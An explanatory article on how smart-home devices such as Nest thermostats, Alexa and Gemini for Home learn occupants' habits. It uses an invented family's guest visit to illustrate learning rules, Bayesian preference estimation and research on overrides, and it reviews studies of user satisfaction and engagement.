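# Personalisation by smart-home AI: user satisfaction and user autonomy

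## What a home that learns its occupants' habits is

A smart home is a dwelling whose heating, lights, locks, speakers and other appliances share a network with sensors and software, so that they can respond to signals as well as manual controls. Many smart homes offer little more than control by phone, but others adjust themselves to the people who live in them. Personalisation means using data about particular people to change what a device does to fit them, and that data may be only a preference somebody typed in. In habit learning, the device infers routines and preferences from what people do. For example, after a few days of adjustments, a habit-learning thermostat heats the house to 20°C by seven in the morning because its owners kept choosing that setting.

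Heating shows how the parts of a smart home work together. Sensors measure a room's temperature, detect somebody walking past the thermostat or report where a phone is. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with its target and turns the boiler on or off. A phone app shows the settings and lets the owner change them when away from home. A server run by the manufacturer passes messages between the phone and the house. Voice assistants depend much more on the server. Amazon (2025) describes its newest assistant, Alexa+, as running on large language models (programs trained on text to interpret and produce language) in the company's cloud. The server also lets a company change its product after the sale. Google, for example, releases new features for its Google Home system every couple of weeks.

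In an invented household, Ana, Ben and their teenage son heat their home to 20°C. Ben chose the devices and keeps the app on his phone. He is the primary user, the household member who installs and manages the devices. Ana and the son live with what he set up. Ana's mother, who wants 23°C, is coming to stay for a week.

The family's 20°C is a setpoint, the temperature a thermostat is set to reach. A schedule is the list of setpoints or actions that a device follows by time of day, such as 20°C from 7 a.m., 17°C from 9 a.m. and 20°C again from 5 p.m. A default is the setting that applies if nobody changes it. An override is a person's manual change to what the device was doing, as when the son turns the dial up to 22°C on a cold evening.

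The effect of an override depends on settings that the person at the dial may never have seen. Google's Nest thermostats are the best-known learning thermostats, and the older models have a habit-learning feature named Auto-Schedule. With Auto-Schedule off, according to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, the son's 22°C lasts only until the next scheduled change, and he can repeat it every evening for a month without altering the schedule. With Auto-Schedule on, the thermostat also uses his change to learn what the household likes, so he may want extra heat only for tonight but unintentionally help to change next week's schedule. Auto-Schedule doesn't change entries that somebody types into the schedule itself, according to Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*.

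### Rules, patterns and stated wishes

The oldest way to make a home fit its occupants is to write rules for it. A rule has a starter (the event that triggers it), an action, and sometimes conditions that must also be met. Ben might write a rule that lowers the heating to 16°C when the last phone leaves the house, if it is a weekday. Amazon calls such rules Routines, and Google mostly calls them automations. They are easy to get wrong. For example, a rule with conditions but no starter looks complete but never runs, so in July 2026 Google's app began to warn people who save one (Horne, 2026, *Google Home’s latest update tackles one of voice control’s biggest annoyances*).

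Hobbyists get a lot out of automation rules. Barricelli, Fogli and colleagues (2024), in *What People Think About Green Smart Homes*, surveyed 36 experienced users, whose rules switched off the climate control when a window stayed open, started the washing machine when the solar panels were producing, and turned off computer monitors a few seconds after the office chair emptied. Most people never write such rules. In the same researchers' wider survey of 111 people, 63 owned at least one smart device, and only 26 of those had ever written an automation. Half of the owners knew that the tools existed but had not used them. Only a fifth of the 26 who had written automations reported no trouble. Nearly all the respondents lived in Italy and 73% had a degree, so the survey does not represent the general public, though such a group would probably find rule-writing easier than most. Ten of the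 26 shared the job with somebody else at home, and nine of those ten had seen their rules clash with another person's. That is a tiny group, but it is a reminder that automation can cause conflict between occupants even when the home does not learn their habits.

With habit learning, nobody has to write a schedule. Ben hangs the thermostat on the wall, everybody turns the ring as they please, and the thermostat builds a schedule from those adjustments. The drawback is that nobody has stated what they want, so the software has to infer it, which is harder than it looks.

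Stated wishes fall somewhere between the two. A person tells an assistant in ordinary words what they like, and the assistant stores it and applies it later. In Amazon's example of a family dinner, Alexa+ can suggest a recipe or restaurant that takes into account that one person loves pizza, a daughter is vegetarian and a partner eats gluten-free. Google's equivalent, Gemini for Home, lets people save facts such as a nanny's name, and the assistant can then use the cameras to answer "When did the nanny come home?" This lasting memory is separate from the short memory that lets an assistant follow a conversation. Horne describes the short memory as a 15-minute window, within which a person who has asked for the kitchen lights can say "Dim it to 50%" without naming them again.

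In practice, these ways of personalising a home overlap. Alexa+ users can dictate a Routine aloud instead of building it in the app. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), Alexa can also learn a customer's preferences and propose a Routine, such as brewing coffee when the morning alarm goes off. The customer still has to accept the Routine.

### What the main products do in late 2026

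Only some Nest thermostats learn. According to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, the Nest Thermostat E and the Nest Learning Thermostats build or adjust schedules from people's temperature changes, whereas the plain Nest Thermostat follows a schedule that people set, with optional energy-saving suggestions. The newest model, the fourth-generation Learning Thermostat, has a feature called Smart Schedule, which learns from temperature adjustments and also uses the phone's location and a motion sensor to retime the night setting or add energy-saving temperatures (Google, *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*). Schenck (2026), in *Google Home app will show estimated Nest Thermostat energy savings next month*, reported that from December owners of this model would be able to use other makers' temperature sensors and choose which one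 takes priority at what hour, such as the living room in the evening and the bedroom at night. A family with several bedrooms would have to decide which bedroom takes priority.

Amazon's habit learning began with Hunches, a feature it introduced in the United States in 2018. According to TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*, if somebody said "Goodnight" while a smart light was still on, Alexa offered to turn it off. A person had to agree by voice or by a tap on the phone. Amazon later let customers drop the confirmation. Alexa+ now builds on Hunches with more sensors. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, says Alexa+ can learn a household's patterns, start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person, and warn that a garage door is unlocked. Alexa+ is available to all customers in the United States and Canada for $19.99 a month, or free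 with Amazon Prime, and is in early access in some other countries.

Gemini for Home is Google's replacement for its older voice assistant, Google Assistant. It launched in early access in October 2025, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. It was still in early access in late November 2026, when Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and more* that Google would retire the older assistant from smart-home devices in August 2027. Basic home control is free, and a subscription adds features such as Home Brief, a daily summary of what the cameras recorded. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, when one person switches a home to Gemini, the change applies immediately to everyone who lives there, and nobody can switch it back.

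All of these products act when a person speaks to them or taps a screen. They differ in what they do unprompted and in whether that behaviour is on by default. Amazon describes its approach in *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off* and *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*.

| Feature | What happens when nobody has asked | Starting setting |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Auto-Schedule (Nest Thermostat E, older Nest Learning Thermostats) | The thermostat changes its own schedule | On |
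| Google: Smart Schedule (fourth-generation Nest Learning Thermostat) | On "Automatic", it changes the schedule and then sends a notification; on "Suggestions", it sends a proposal and waits for a yes | The owner can pick Automatic, Suggestions or Off |
| Amazon: Hunches, as suggestions | Alexa offers an action and waits for a yes | On |
| Amazon: Hunches, as automatic actions | Alexa operates lights, plugs and switches | Off until somebody sets it up |
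| Google: Gemini for Home automations with camera starters | The action runs whenever the camera picks up the event, such as a car door left open | None until somebody writes one |
| Google: Gemini for Home spoken requests | Nothing; the assistant waits for "Hey Google" | Not applicable |

Amazon turns on advice for everybody but acts automatically only for those who opt in. Google's older learning thermostats act from the first day, and an owner who wants a fixed schedule has to turn the learning off. Google's newer Smart Schedule is somewhat closer to Amazon's approach because it offers a mode that requires the owner's approval first.

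Two systems can also end up controlling the same boiler. A thermostat may be following its own schedule when Alexa turns the heating down on a hunch that everyone has gone to bed. Amazon's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020) describes a solution for device makers, a software link through which the thermostat's maker and Alexa exchange information about which of them the customer has put in charge. Amazon also told the makers to update their products so that customers would know which one was in charge.

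### How many people have one

The largest figure in circulation is Amazon's count of over 600 million Alexa devices. Many homes have several, and many of the speakers only play music and set timers. Usage figures are more relevant. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of the Alexa+ launch in Japan in October 2026, reports an Amazon manager's statement that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan over the past year, for a customer base in the millions. The manager's examples were people telling Alexa to switch on the air conditioning or turn off the lights. These are commands, and the total does not separate them from actions that Alexa took unasked.

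Amazon reported in July 2026 that smart-home engagement (how often and how long people use a device or its features) rose by nearly 50% during a customer's first month with Alexa+, and that these customers set up twice as many Routines. People try things out in the first month, and the customers who upgraded early may well be the keenest, so the figure is weak evidence of how the same homes will run a year later. The increase in Routines does suggest that people write more rules when writing them is easier, which fits the difficulties that Barricelli and colleagues found with the older tools.

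### The week of the visit

Suppose Ben installed one of the older learning thermostats a year ago. Google explains that after about the first week, such a thermostat ignores single adjustments and learns only from at least two similar ones. If Ben makes similar adjustments on two weekdays in a row, the thermostat changes its schedule for all five weekdays.

Ana's mother arrives on a Sunday. At six in the evening on Monday and again on Tuesday, she turns the thermostat up from 20°C to 23°C. Google's published rule doesn't distinguish between the people who adjust the thermostat, so it now heats the house to 23°C at six every weekday. She is delighted that she no longer has to get up. She goes home on Saturday, but on Monday the thermostat still heats the house to 23°C for three people who want 20°C. Ben turns it down, but under the same rule one correction is not enough to change the schedule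 back.

If learning had been off, she would have had to turn the ring every evening, and her visit would not have changed the family's schedule. The newest model of the thermostat, set to "Suggestions", would have proposed the change in the app on Ben's phone, leaving him to accept or reject a temperature his mother-in-law had chosen.

People buy these devices because they like getting up in a house that is already warm, and they tend to like them more the less they have to think about them. But Ana, Ben and their son no longer choose the settings that the home chooses for them, and Ana's mother may have influenced those settings without knowing it. People disagree about how many of these choices a household can hand over while its members remain autonomous, in the sense of governing their lives by aims they would endorse on reflection.

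## How devices learn habits, and what behaviour reveals about preferences

Ana and Ben's thermostat could learn only from people turning its dial, so it kept heating the house for a guest who had left. Other habit-learning devices have the same difficulty. Most work in a loop, and errors can enter at every step: they sense what is happening, infer who is home, infer a schedule and the settings people prefer, act, and then treat people's corrections as new data.

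### The learning loop

Motion detectors often miss people. They respond to a warm body that moves, so a room where someone is reading on the sofa can register as empty. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, analysed records from ecobee thermostats, whose owners can donate their data to researchers. They cite an earlier experiment in which motion detectors picked people up only 33% of the time when they were present, though false alarms were rare, at 3%.

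Next, the device has to infer who is in, or for most thermostats, whether anybody is. When two detections were up to 30 minutes apart, Kane and Sharma counted the person as present in between, assuming they had sat still. When they allowed gaps of up to two hours, they found more long evenings at home, but this could also count somebody as present who had gone out to dinner. Thermostat makers also have to choose a limit. If it is too short, the heating goes down while people are in, and if it is too long, the boiler heats an empty house.

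The device infers a schedule by generalising from repeated changes. Under Google's rules for the older Nest thermostats, making similar temperature changes on two consecutive Mondays changes the schedule for every Monday, but making them on a Friday and a Saturday changes it for all seven days. A family that stays up late with the heating on for those two evenings may therefore find the house warm late on the following Tuesday. The thermostat is more sensitive to changes in its first week, and this period starts again when the household first switches from heating to cooling, so a guest who visits in the first hot week of summer has more influence on the schedule than one who visits in August.

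The device also has to infer which settings people prefer, either by copying what they last chose or by estimating a steadier preference behind their choices. Then it acts, often ahead of time. If 21°C is scheduled for 7 a.m., a Nest thermostat may turn the heating on at 6 a.m., depending on the weather and how quickly the house has warmed up before.

People's corrections feed back into what the device learns. While the thermostat is learning, every time Ana's son asks for heat, his request also becomes evidence of what the household wants. According to Google, a change in the app counts exactly as much as a turn of the ring. Designers have dealt with the ambiguity of such requests in very different ways.

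### Putting a price on discomfort

Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, wanted a home that programs itself. In *The Neural Network House* (1998), he argued that home automation had never become popular because its benefits seldom outweighed its drawbacks. One drawback was the programming, since typical residents did not even want to program their video recorders. He and his colleagues fitted a real house, which later writers call the Adaptive House, with more than 75 sensors and with controls for the heating, hot water, lighting and ventilation.

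The heating controller is the best-documented part. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat* (1996), treated heating as a problem of minimising one cost, averaged over time:

cost = e(u) + m(x)

Here u is whether to run the furnace, and e(u) is the cost of the gas. The state of the house, x, consists of its temperature and whether anybody is home, and m(x) is what the researchers call the occupant's "misery".

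To add misery to a gas bill, Mozer and colleagues had to price it in dollars. They took the hours of productive work a person would lose by spending a whole day in a home 5°C colder than they like, and multiplied that by hourly pay. They set the pay at $28 and tried losses of between one and three hours. Misery costs nothing within 1°C of the preferred temperature, which they set at 22.5°C, and beyond that margin its cost grows with the square of the distance. A house at 18.5°C is 3°C outside the margin, so with a loss of one hour, misery costs (3² ÷ 25) × $28, or about $10 a day, which is 42 cents an hour. With a loss of three hours, it costs $1.26 an hour. Running the furnace costs 71 cents an hour. When nobody is home, misery costs nothing at any temperature.

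Every ten minutes, the controller compares possible on-and-off sequences for the furnace over the next two hours. It weights the discomfort each would cause by the probability that somebody will be home, picks the cheapest sequence and carries out its first step. It has to look ahead because houses warm slowly. By the researchers' figures for the house and furnace, heating from 18°C to 22.5°C takes nearly an hour when it is freezing outside.

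The learned part of the heating controller predicts whether the resident will be home. A look-up table covers the resident's regular routine. A small neural network, a program that fits patterns to examples, predicts what the table misses, using the day of the week and the resident's recent comings and goings. Mozer and colleagues trained the predictor on five months of real records from the one-person house and tested it on the next month. They repeated this for three different stretches of the data and compared the controller with ordinary ways of running the heating.

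| Heating policy | Average daily cost if a cold day loses 1 hour of work | Average daily cost if it loses 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| 22.5°C all the time | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| 22.5°C when somebody is in, 18°C when not | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Timer that drops to 18°C for the resident's average working hours | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The predictive controller had the lowest costs in both columns, beating its closest rival by 10%. The resident's comings and goings were real, but the researchers simulated the house, held the outdoor temperature at 0°C and gave the controller an accurate model of everything except the resident's movements. They also put the timer at a slight disadvantage by having it turn the heating up only half an hour before the resident's average return, although the house needs almost an hour to warm. The costs in the table combine comfort and gas,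 since, as Mozer and colleagues remark, anybody who only wants a lower heating bill can switch the furnace off.

Their controller learned when the resident would be in, but not what temperature the resident liked. The real house had a control panel for changing the setpoint, but the simulations fixed it at 22.5°C. Somebody also had to choose the price of misery, which matters a great deal in a shared home. If the price depends on salary, the controller gives no weight to the discomfort of Ana and Ben's teenage son, who has no salary.

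### Estimating a preference from noisy evidence

Bayesian updating is a standard way to estimate what somebody likes from partly reliable evidence. It starts from a provisional estimate, called the prior, and moves it towards each new input. The size of the move depends on how uncertain the estimate still is and how noisy the inputs are.

Suppose that Ben's thermostat worked this way, with illustrative numbers. The prior is 20°C with a variance of 1, which means that there are about two chances in three that the household's true preference lies between 19°C and 21°C. Each day somebody sets a temperature, and the model treats it as the true preference plus random noise with a variance of 4. A typical input is therefore about 2°C off, which is reasonable for people who turn dials for all sorts of passing reasons. After n inputs, the estimate is

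(prior mean ÷ prior variance + sum of inputs ÷ noise variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + n ÷ noise variance)

Ana's mother then stays for seven days and sets 23°C every day. The estimate becomes (20 + 161 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 + 7 ÷ 4), which is 60.25 ÷ 2.75, or about 21.9°C. When she leaves, the family sets 20°C every day, and after n of those days the estimate is 21 ÷ (11 + n) degrees too high. After a week it is still about 21.2°C, and it takes 31 days to come within half a degree of what the family wants.

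The effect of a week's visit takes a month to wear off because each new setting has less influence on the estimate than the one before. The guest's first setting closed a fifth of the gap between the estimate and 23°C, but the family's first setting after she left closed only a twelfth of the gap between the estimate and 20°C. The influence shrinks because the model is built on the assumption that the household has one fixed preference, so a setting from last winter counts as much as yesterday's.

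A model can give older inputs less weight if it includes drift in preferences. In the simplest version, the variance of the estimate grows by 0.2 every night, and with these numbers each new input always moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards that input.

| | Estimate without forgetting | Estimate with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the 7-day visit | 21.9°C | 22.4°C |
| After 7 ordinary days | 21.2°C | 20.5°C |
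| After 31 ordinary days | 20.5°C | 20.0°C |

Giving less weight to older adjustments, known as forgetting, lets the thermostat return to within half a degree of the family's usual temperature a week after a guest leaves, instead of a month. But it also makes the thermostat follow the guest's preferences more closely during her visit, and it would do the same for any other temporary change. No rate of forgetting suits both a visit and a lasting change, such as a new baby, because the dial adjustments look the same for the first week.

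The model also treats her seven settings as separate pieces of evidence, although they all have the same cause, her stay in the house. If it counted the whole visit as one input, the estimate would rise only to 20.6°C, but it would need information about the visit to do that.

Even the 31-day figure is optimistic, because it requires somebody to set 20°C by hand every day. Most people who find the house a little too warm do nothing, or get used to it. If the model ignores days when nobody touches the dial, the estimate stays at 21.9°C. If it counts those days as approval, the estimate still doesn't move, but its variance shrinks, so later corrections change it less. After 31 such days, the family would have to set 20°C by hand for another 119 days to bring the estimate within half a degree of 20°C.

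### Language models that keep notes on preferences

People who tell an assistant in words what setting they want can also say why they want it. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, built IoTGPT, an assistant that uses a large language model to control devices on Samsung's SmartThings platform. If somebody tells it to "make the bedroom ready for sleep", it breaks the request into subtasks, such as setting the air conditioner and dimming the light. It writes the commands for each subtask with the numbers left blank, then fills in the blanks using the person's stored preferences.

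The program stores preferences in a separate table for each context, such as sleeping or exercising. Each table gives a preferred level for properties of the home such as temperature, brightness and noise. Because the tables describe the room and not the device, the program can carry a preference from one device to another. If someone always runs the air conditioner cold at bedtime, the program will run the fan fast in a house that has only a fan. The program shows the person its proposed commands once before it runs them, and the person can change them in ordinary language. It adds those changes to the record from which it periodically rebuilds the tables, so it learns from corrections as a thermostat does, but it also records the context of each one.

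Yu and colleagues tested IoTGPT on 15 people aged 24 to 32, in sessions of 60 to 80 minutes. In one study, participants rated how IoTGPT and two earlier language-model assistants, SAGE and Sasha, handled eight vague requests such as "Help me cool off". On a seven-point scale for how well the device settings matched user preferences, IoTGPT scored 6.0, SAGE 3.0 and Sasha 2.2. When the researchers changed some of the devices in the simulated home, IoTGPT's score fell only to 5.6. In a second study, participants set up automations of increasing difficulty with IoTGPT, SAGE and Samsung's ordinary app. IoTGPT had the lightest workload and the best usability scores. It was roughly 70% to 75% faster when its memory held subtasks from earlier requests than when its memory was empty.

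In these studies, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, generate 100 records of an imaginary person's device use, because collecting months of habits from 15 people was impractical. IoTGPT drew its tables from those records. The researchers explained the tables to the participants, who judged whether the results fitted the tables rather than their own preferences. The ratings are good evidence that the program can apply a preference profile to a vague request. They don't show whether it can learn an accurate profile from a real household, which is the hard part of habit learning.

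The system may also add actions that nobody requested. If the records suggest that a person cares about security, it may add "lock the windows" to a request that did not mention windows. Yu and colleagues regard many of these additions as useful, and the person can remove them at the review. They acknowledge problems when preferences conflict. For a person who likes a bedroom both cool and quiet, the prototype turns on the noisy air conditioner, because its model of the home leaves out side effects. It also infers the context only from the words of the request, so it could take Ana's mother into account only if somebody mentioned her.

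### What the first Nest owners found

The best evidence on how learning devices work in real households is now old. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households between February and September 2012, a few months after the first Nest went on sale. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when they came and went, how they changed the thermostat and how they reacted to it. The Nest owners were mostly well-off and good with technology, and 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostat were men.

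Besides Auto-Schedule, the thermostat had Auto-Away, which switched to an energy-saving temperature when the motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. Most participants liked the Nest, especially its looks and phone app, but were much less happy with its learning.

One man told the researchers in February that his thermostat understood what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of taking it off the wall. He had turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, who disliked the heat, and the thermostat had learned the lower setting as a routine. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. He complained that it ran on a schedule his family didn't follow.

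Auto-Away sometimes switched on when people were home and stayed off when they were out. One participant was working at home when the house grew hot, and he found that it had reached about 80°F (27°C) because the thermostat had registered the house as empty. He turned Auto-Away off, but for the next six hours he still walked past the sensor once an hour, just in case. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away wasted energy at some point by failing to switch on.

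Yang and Newman write that learning worked "well enough" for more than half of their participants. They name nine such people and eight who found that it worked poorly or were annoyed by it. Nine is more than half of those 17, but not of the 23 people they interviewed. Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures, so learning worked best for the people whose schedules would have been easiest to enter by hand.

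The interviews also show why a record of adjustments is a poor guide to what people want. One man turned the dial constantly in his first week "because it was fun to do", and the thermostat produced a schedule he called "crazy". He erased it and started again, making only three adjustments a day so that the thermostat would have less to memorise. By then he was turning the dial partly to teach the device, so his settings no longer reflected only how warm he wanted to be. After he later deleted some temporary changes from the schedule, the thermostat stopped learning. He never found out why, but thought it was probably his own fault.

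Yang and Newman argue that more sensors would not solve the problem, because some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They make three proposals instead. One, exception flagging, would let the device learn silently from ordinary inputs but allow people to mark an unusual one for it to leave out of its learning. In the Bayesian example, if Ana's mother or Ben had flagged her settings, the estimate would have stayed at 20°C throughout. The software would be easy to write, but people do not always know at the time that they are making an exception, and nobody knows the best time to ask them afterwards.

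Incidental intelligibility means explaining the learning in small pieces while people are doing something else with the device. Few owners will study a thermostat, and most wonder how it works only when something goes wrong. Yang and Newman report that Mozer, after living with his own system, similarly concluded that an adaptive home should educate its occupants so that they can cope when it fails. Constrained engagement means asking people for occasional, considered input without pestering them, since a home may eventually contain dozens of such devices. Yang and Newman thought the Nest mostly got this right, because people enjoyed checking its record of their energy use and changed their settings when they saw how long the air conditioner had been running.

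Some of these features have since appeared in commercial products. Google says the newest Nest thermostat can display a message that it is learning from a change when somebody adjusts it, which is a modest form of incidental intelligibility. Its "Suggestions" mode lets the owner object only after the thermostat has made an inference, so it falls short of exception flagging. For households whose routine has changed, Google offers a reset that permanently erases all the learned temperatures. A family that used it to remove a guest's 23°C setting would also lose its own learned settings.

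### What an override reveals

Far more data on overrides have accumulated since 2012. Kane and Sharma's records came from 27,764 ecobee thermostats, sampled every five minutes. Among 1,410 homes whose owners reported living alone, they focused on people who had changed the temperature by hand at least ten times. For each override, they measured how far the person moved the setpoint and how long it had been since the setpoint last changed, counting only periods when the sensors suggested someone was home.

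People make large overrides sooner than small ones. Half of the 2°F (1.1°C) overrides came within about 30 minutes of the previous change, and half of the 8°F (4.4°C) ones within about 15. Kane and Sharma fit the heating-season data with the curve t = 0.58 × e^(−0.074d), where d is the size of the override in degrees Fahrenheit and t is the time in hours by which half of the overrides of that size have come. They suggest that electricity companies could use such a model to choose temperature changes small and short enough for most people to leave alone.

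The curve covers only people who did override, so it doesn't show how many people would put up with a house that was 2°F too cold. It also rests on the assumptions that people override for comfort and that the new setting is comfortable, and the data cast doubt on both. Nearly 60% of overrides increased energy use, as one would expect of people who were too cold in winter or too hot in summer, but some 40% reduced it. Over half of all overrides corrected a setting the person had made earlier, not one from the schedule. Only about 28% of people made no further change within an hour of their first manual change.

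People are often still searching for the right setting when a learning device records their choice as a preference. Kane and Sharma offer another reason why a setting may not reflect a preference. Some people, about 30% according to earlier research, believe that a thermostat works like a tap, so that turning it further brings heat faster. They may set 25°C to reach 21°C sooner, although an ordinary boiler heats the room at the same speed either way. A thermostat that copies 25°C into the schedule then records a temperature they did not want.

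A single household can be hard to predict even when behaviour is regular across thousands of homes. In *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (ASHRAE Journal, 2021), researcher Brent Huchuk described looking for thermostats whose owners repeatedly overrode them under similar conditions, so that software could predict the next override. The conditions varied surprisingly widely, and most thermostats provided few examples. This is a problem for habit learning, which depends on repetition within one household, and may be why Google generalises from as few as two repetitions.

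### What doing nothing reveals

Most people leave the thermostat alone on most days, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are content with its settings. Méndez, Meier and colleagues (*Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, 2026) followed 1,263 Californian households with ecobee thermostats from 2017 to 2025. In 63.4% of them, people used only the three default schedules (Home, Sleep and Away), with little difference in temperature between them. This group's settings did not drift over the nine years, and did not change detectably even in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home all day.

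These households may have left the settings unchanged because they were satisfied, found the menus awkward, could not predict when they would be home, or never had any sign that another setting would suit them better. Méndez and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between explanations like these. Designing a device to treat an untouched setting as a preference therefore assumes, without evidence, that the household was satisfied.

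Another 3.2% of the households used the same three factory schedules deliberately. In winter, they typically set 65°F (18°C) for Home, 60°F (16°C) for Sleep and 58°F (14°C) for Away, and they ran their heating and cooling far less than the passive majority. Someone who looked only at which schedules people used could not tell the two groups apart.

The names people chose when they wrote their own schedules are a better clue to their preferences. Households invented 514 names, including "yoga", "movie time" and "peak cost". Méndez and colleagues found that the names predicted how the heating and cooling ran, even after allowing for the type of household, the year and the weather. In hours with a solar-related label, the air conditioning ran about 307 seconds longer per hour, which fits people cooling the house while their panels are producing. In hours with a customised name for being away,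 the heating ran 101 fewer seconds per hour. The study covers volunteers with one brand of thermostat, who tend to have newer and larger homes and higher incomes, and it shows associations, not causes. Still, a name like "yoga" records the purpose of a setting, which a number alone does not, and a language-model assistant could use it as context, as IoTGPT uses the wording of a request.

### Several people and one dial

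Most of the clearest results come from homes with one occupant. Mozer and colleagues tested their controller on the movements of a single resident, and Kane and Sharma started with people who lived alone to avoid having to separate one person's behaviour from another's. Among these people, half of the 2°F heating overrides came within 28 minutes, compared with 30 minutes when Kane and Sharma analysed all the homes. They concluded that social factors have little effect on how quickly people react. They may well be right, but the timing doesn't show whose preference an override expresses in a shared home.

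A household's data mix the behaviour of different people. If Ana leaves at seven, her son at eight and Ben at ten, and the son is back by four, the house looks occupied for most of the day, although no one person is home for most of it. If one person sets 20°C and another sets 23°C on alternate days, a model that averages their inputs will settle on 21.5°C, which neither has ever chosen. The person who turns the dial most often has the most influence, even if their reasons have little to do with comfort. Yang and Newman noticed that the people who had bought the thermostat used its advanced features, while others in the home often treated it like the old one. One father in their study set the schedule by hand because he did not want the device to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to change it when they went out.

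The records would be no clearer about the week of the visit. They would show that somebody turned the heating up on two evenings, and that the new schedule did so on a few evenings after that and nobody turned it back down. They would look the same whether Ana and Ben had enjoyed the extra warmth or had been too hot but too polite to turn it down in front of her mother.

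## Satisfaction and engagement: what they measure and what studies found

The thermostat's records can't show whether Ana and Ben enjoyed the extra warmth, but researchers could ask them. This would measure satisfaction, which is how well people say a device meets their wishes. Manufacturers more often report engagement, which is how much people use a device, because their servers can record it automatically. Some researchers ask people whether they intend to keep using a device, and a few measure a benefit directly, such as a lower gas bill. These four measures can move in opposite directions within a week, although each seems to show whether a smart home is any good.

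### One household, four measures

Once the thermostat has learned to heat the house to 23°C in the evening, Ana's mother is more satisfied with it and stops touching it, so her engagement falls to zero. After she has gone home, Ben turns the heating back down on two evenings and opens the app several more times to check that the thermostat has learned. The manufacturer's server records unusually high engagement that week, but Ben is using the thermostat more only because it is wrong.

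If Ben were surveyed that week, he might give the thermostat 4 out of 7 instead of his usual 6. He would still say he intended to keep it, because he threw the old one away and expects this one to improve. The warm evenings have used extra gas, but he can't tell how much from the bill because the weather changed too. To work out the thermostat's effect, he would need to know how much gas the same house would have used in the same weather with the old thermostat.

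Survey answers also depend on who in the home gives them. The son, who turns the dial up on cold evenings, may use the thermostat more than anyone else but like it least. Ana has never opened the app. A researcher who surveys one person per home would probably reach Ben, who chose the thermostat.

Frequent use is a better sign of satisfaction with a voice assistant than with a device that works automatically, because people mostly benefit from a voice assistant by talking to it. But failures can also increase use, as when someone has to ask three times for the kitchen light.

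### What owners say

Most research on why people take up smart homes relies on questionnaires. *Smart home adoption factors*, a 2023 review, lists the twelve main variables in recent studies, including perceived usefulness, perceived enjoyment and intention to use. All twelve concern what people believe, feel or plan, rather than recorded data such as energy bills or frequency of use.

Marikyan, Papagiannidis and Alamanos (2019), in *Do smart homes deliver the promised benefits?*, surveyed 457 Americans who used smart-home technology or had used it in the past. They asked people how satisfied they were with the technology, how useful and enjoyable they found it, how much they trusted it and whether they intended to continue using it. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with the intention to continue when the other factors stayed the same. Satisfaction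 had the strongest association, with a coefficient of 0.37, which means that two people who differed by one standard deviation in satisfaction but matched on everything else would differ by 0.37 of a standard deviation in intention. The coefficients for usefulness, enjoyment and trust were 0.27, 0.19 and 0.12. Gender, income and education made no detectable difference.

The researchers were surprised to find a negative coefficient (−0.12) for the number of device types a person had used, out of 29. They concluded that the more devices people use, the less likely they are to use them again. Their simple correlations don't support this, because people who had used more devices were somewhat more inclined to continue (a correlation of 0.21). Using more devices went with a slightly lower inclination to continue only among people who were equally satisfied, equally trusting and so on.

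Satisfaction and intention are also hard to separate in questionnaires. When the same researchers ran another survey a year later, their satisfaction scale included the statement "Will definitely continue using it". Agreeing with that means reporting an intention, so part of the link between satisfaction and intention comes from the wording. The direction of the link is also uncertain. In *Smart Home Technology Acceptance* (2019), Marikyan, Papagiannidis and Alamanos used answers from 422 users to fit a model in which using the technology leads to satisfaction. In their model for the survey of 457 people, satisfaction leads to the intention to use it. Both may be true, but surveying people once can't show which came first, and the researchers didn't check in either survey whether anyone continued using the technology.

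### Do people value personalisation?

The largest of these surveys, reported in *The exploration of users’ perceived value from personalization and virtual conversational agents* (Hubert, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), asked 1,403 owners of smart-home devices in Germany, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom how much they valued personalisation. They rated three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The one closest to habit learning described technology that learns a person's preferences and adapts its services to them. The average score across the three statements was 4.9, which is moderately favourable.

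Hubert and colleagues expected that people who intended to use more smart devices would already own a wider range of them. They found no significant direct link, but they did find an indirect one through personalisation. People who intended to use more devices valued personalisation more (0.55), and people who valued it owned devices in slightly more categories (0.10). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.06, which is statistically significant but tiny. The model's factors together explained 11% of the differences in what people owned. The researchers concluded from this that personalisation is crucial to the adoption of smart homes.

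That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The model uses people's intention to use more devices in future to explain what they have already bought, so the supposed cause comes after the effect. It is at least as likely that people who own several devices have had more chances to see personalisation work and have come to value it. The researchers measured behaviour as the number of product categories, out of six, in which a person owns or has owned a device, so an unused smart plug in a drawer counts as much as a thermostat that runs all winter. The survey had no satisfaction scale or measure of benefit, and it measured habit with a single question about frequency of use.

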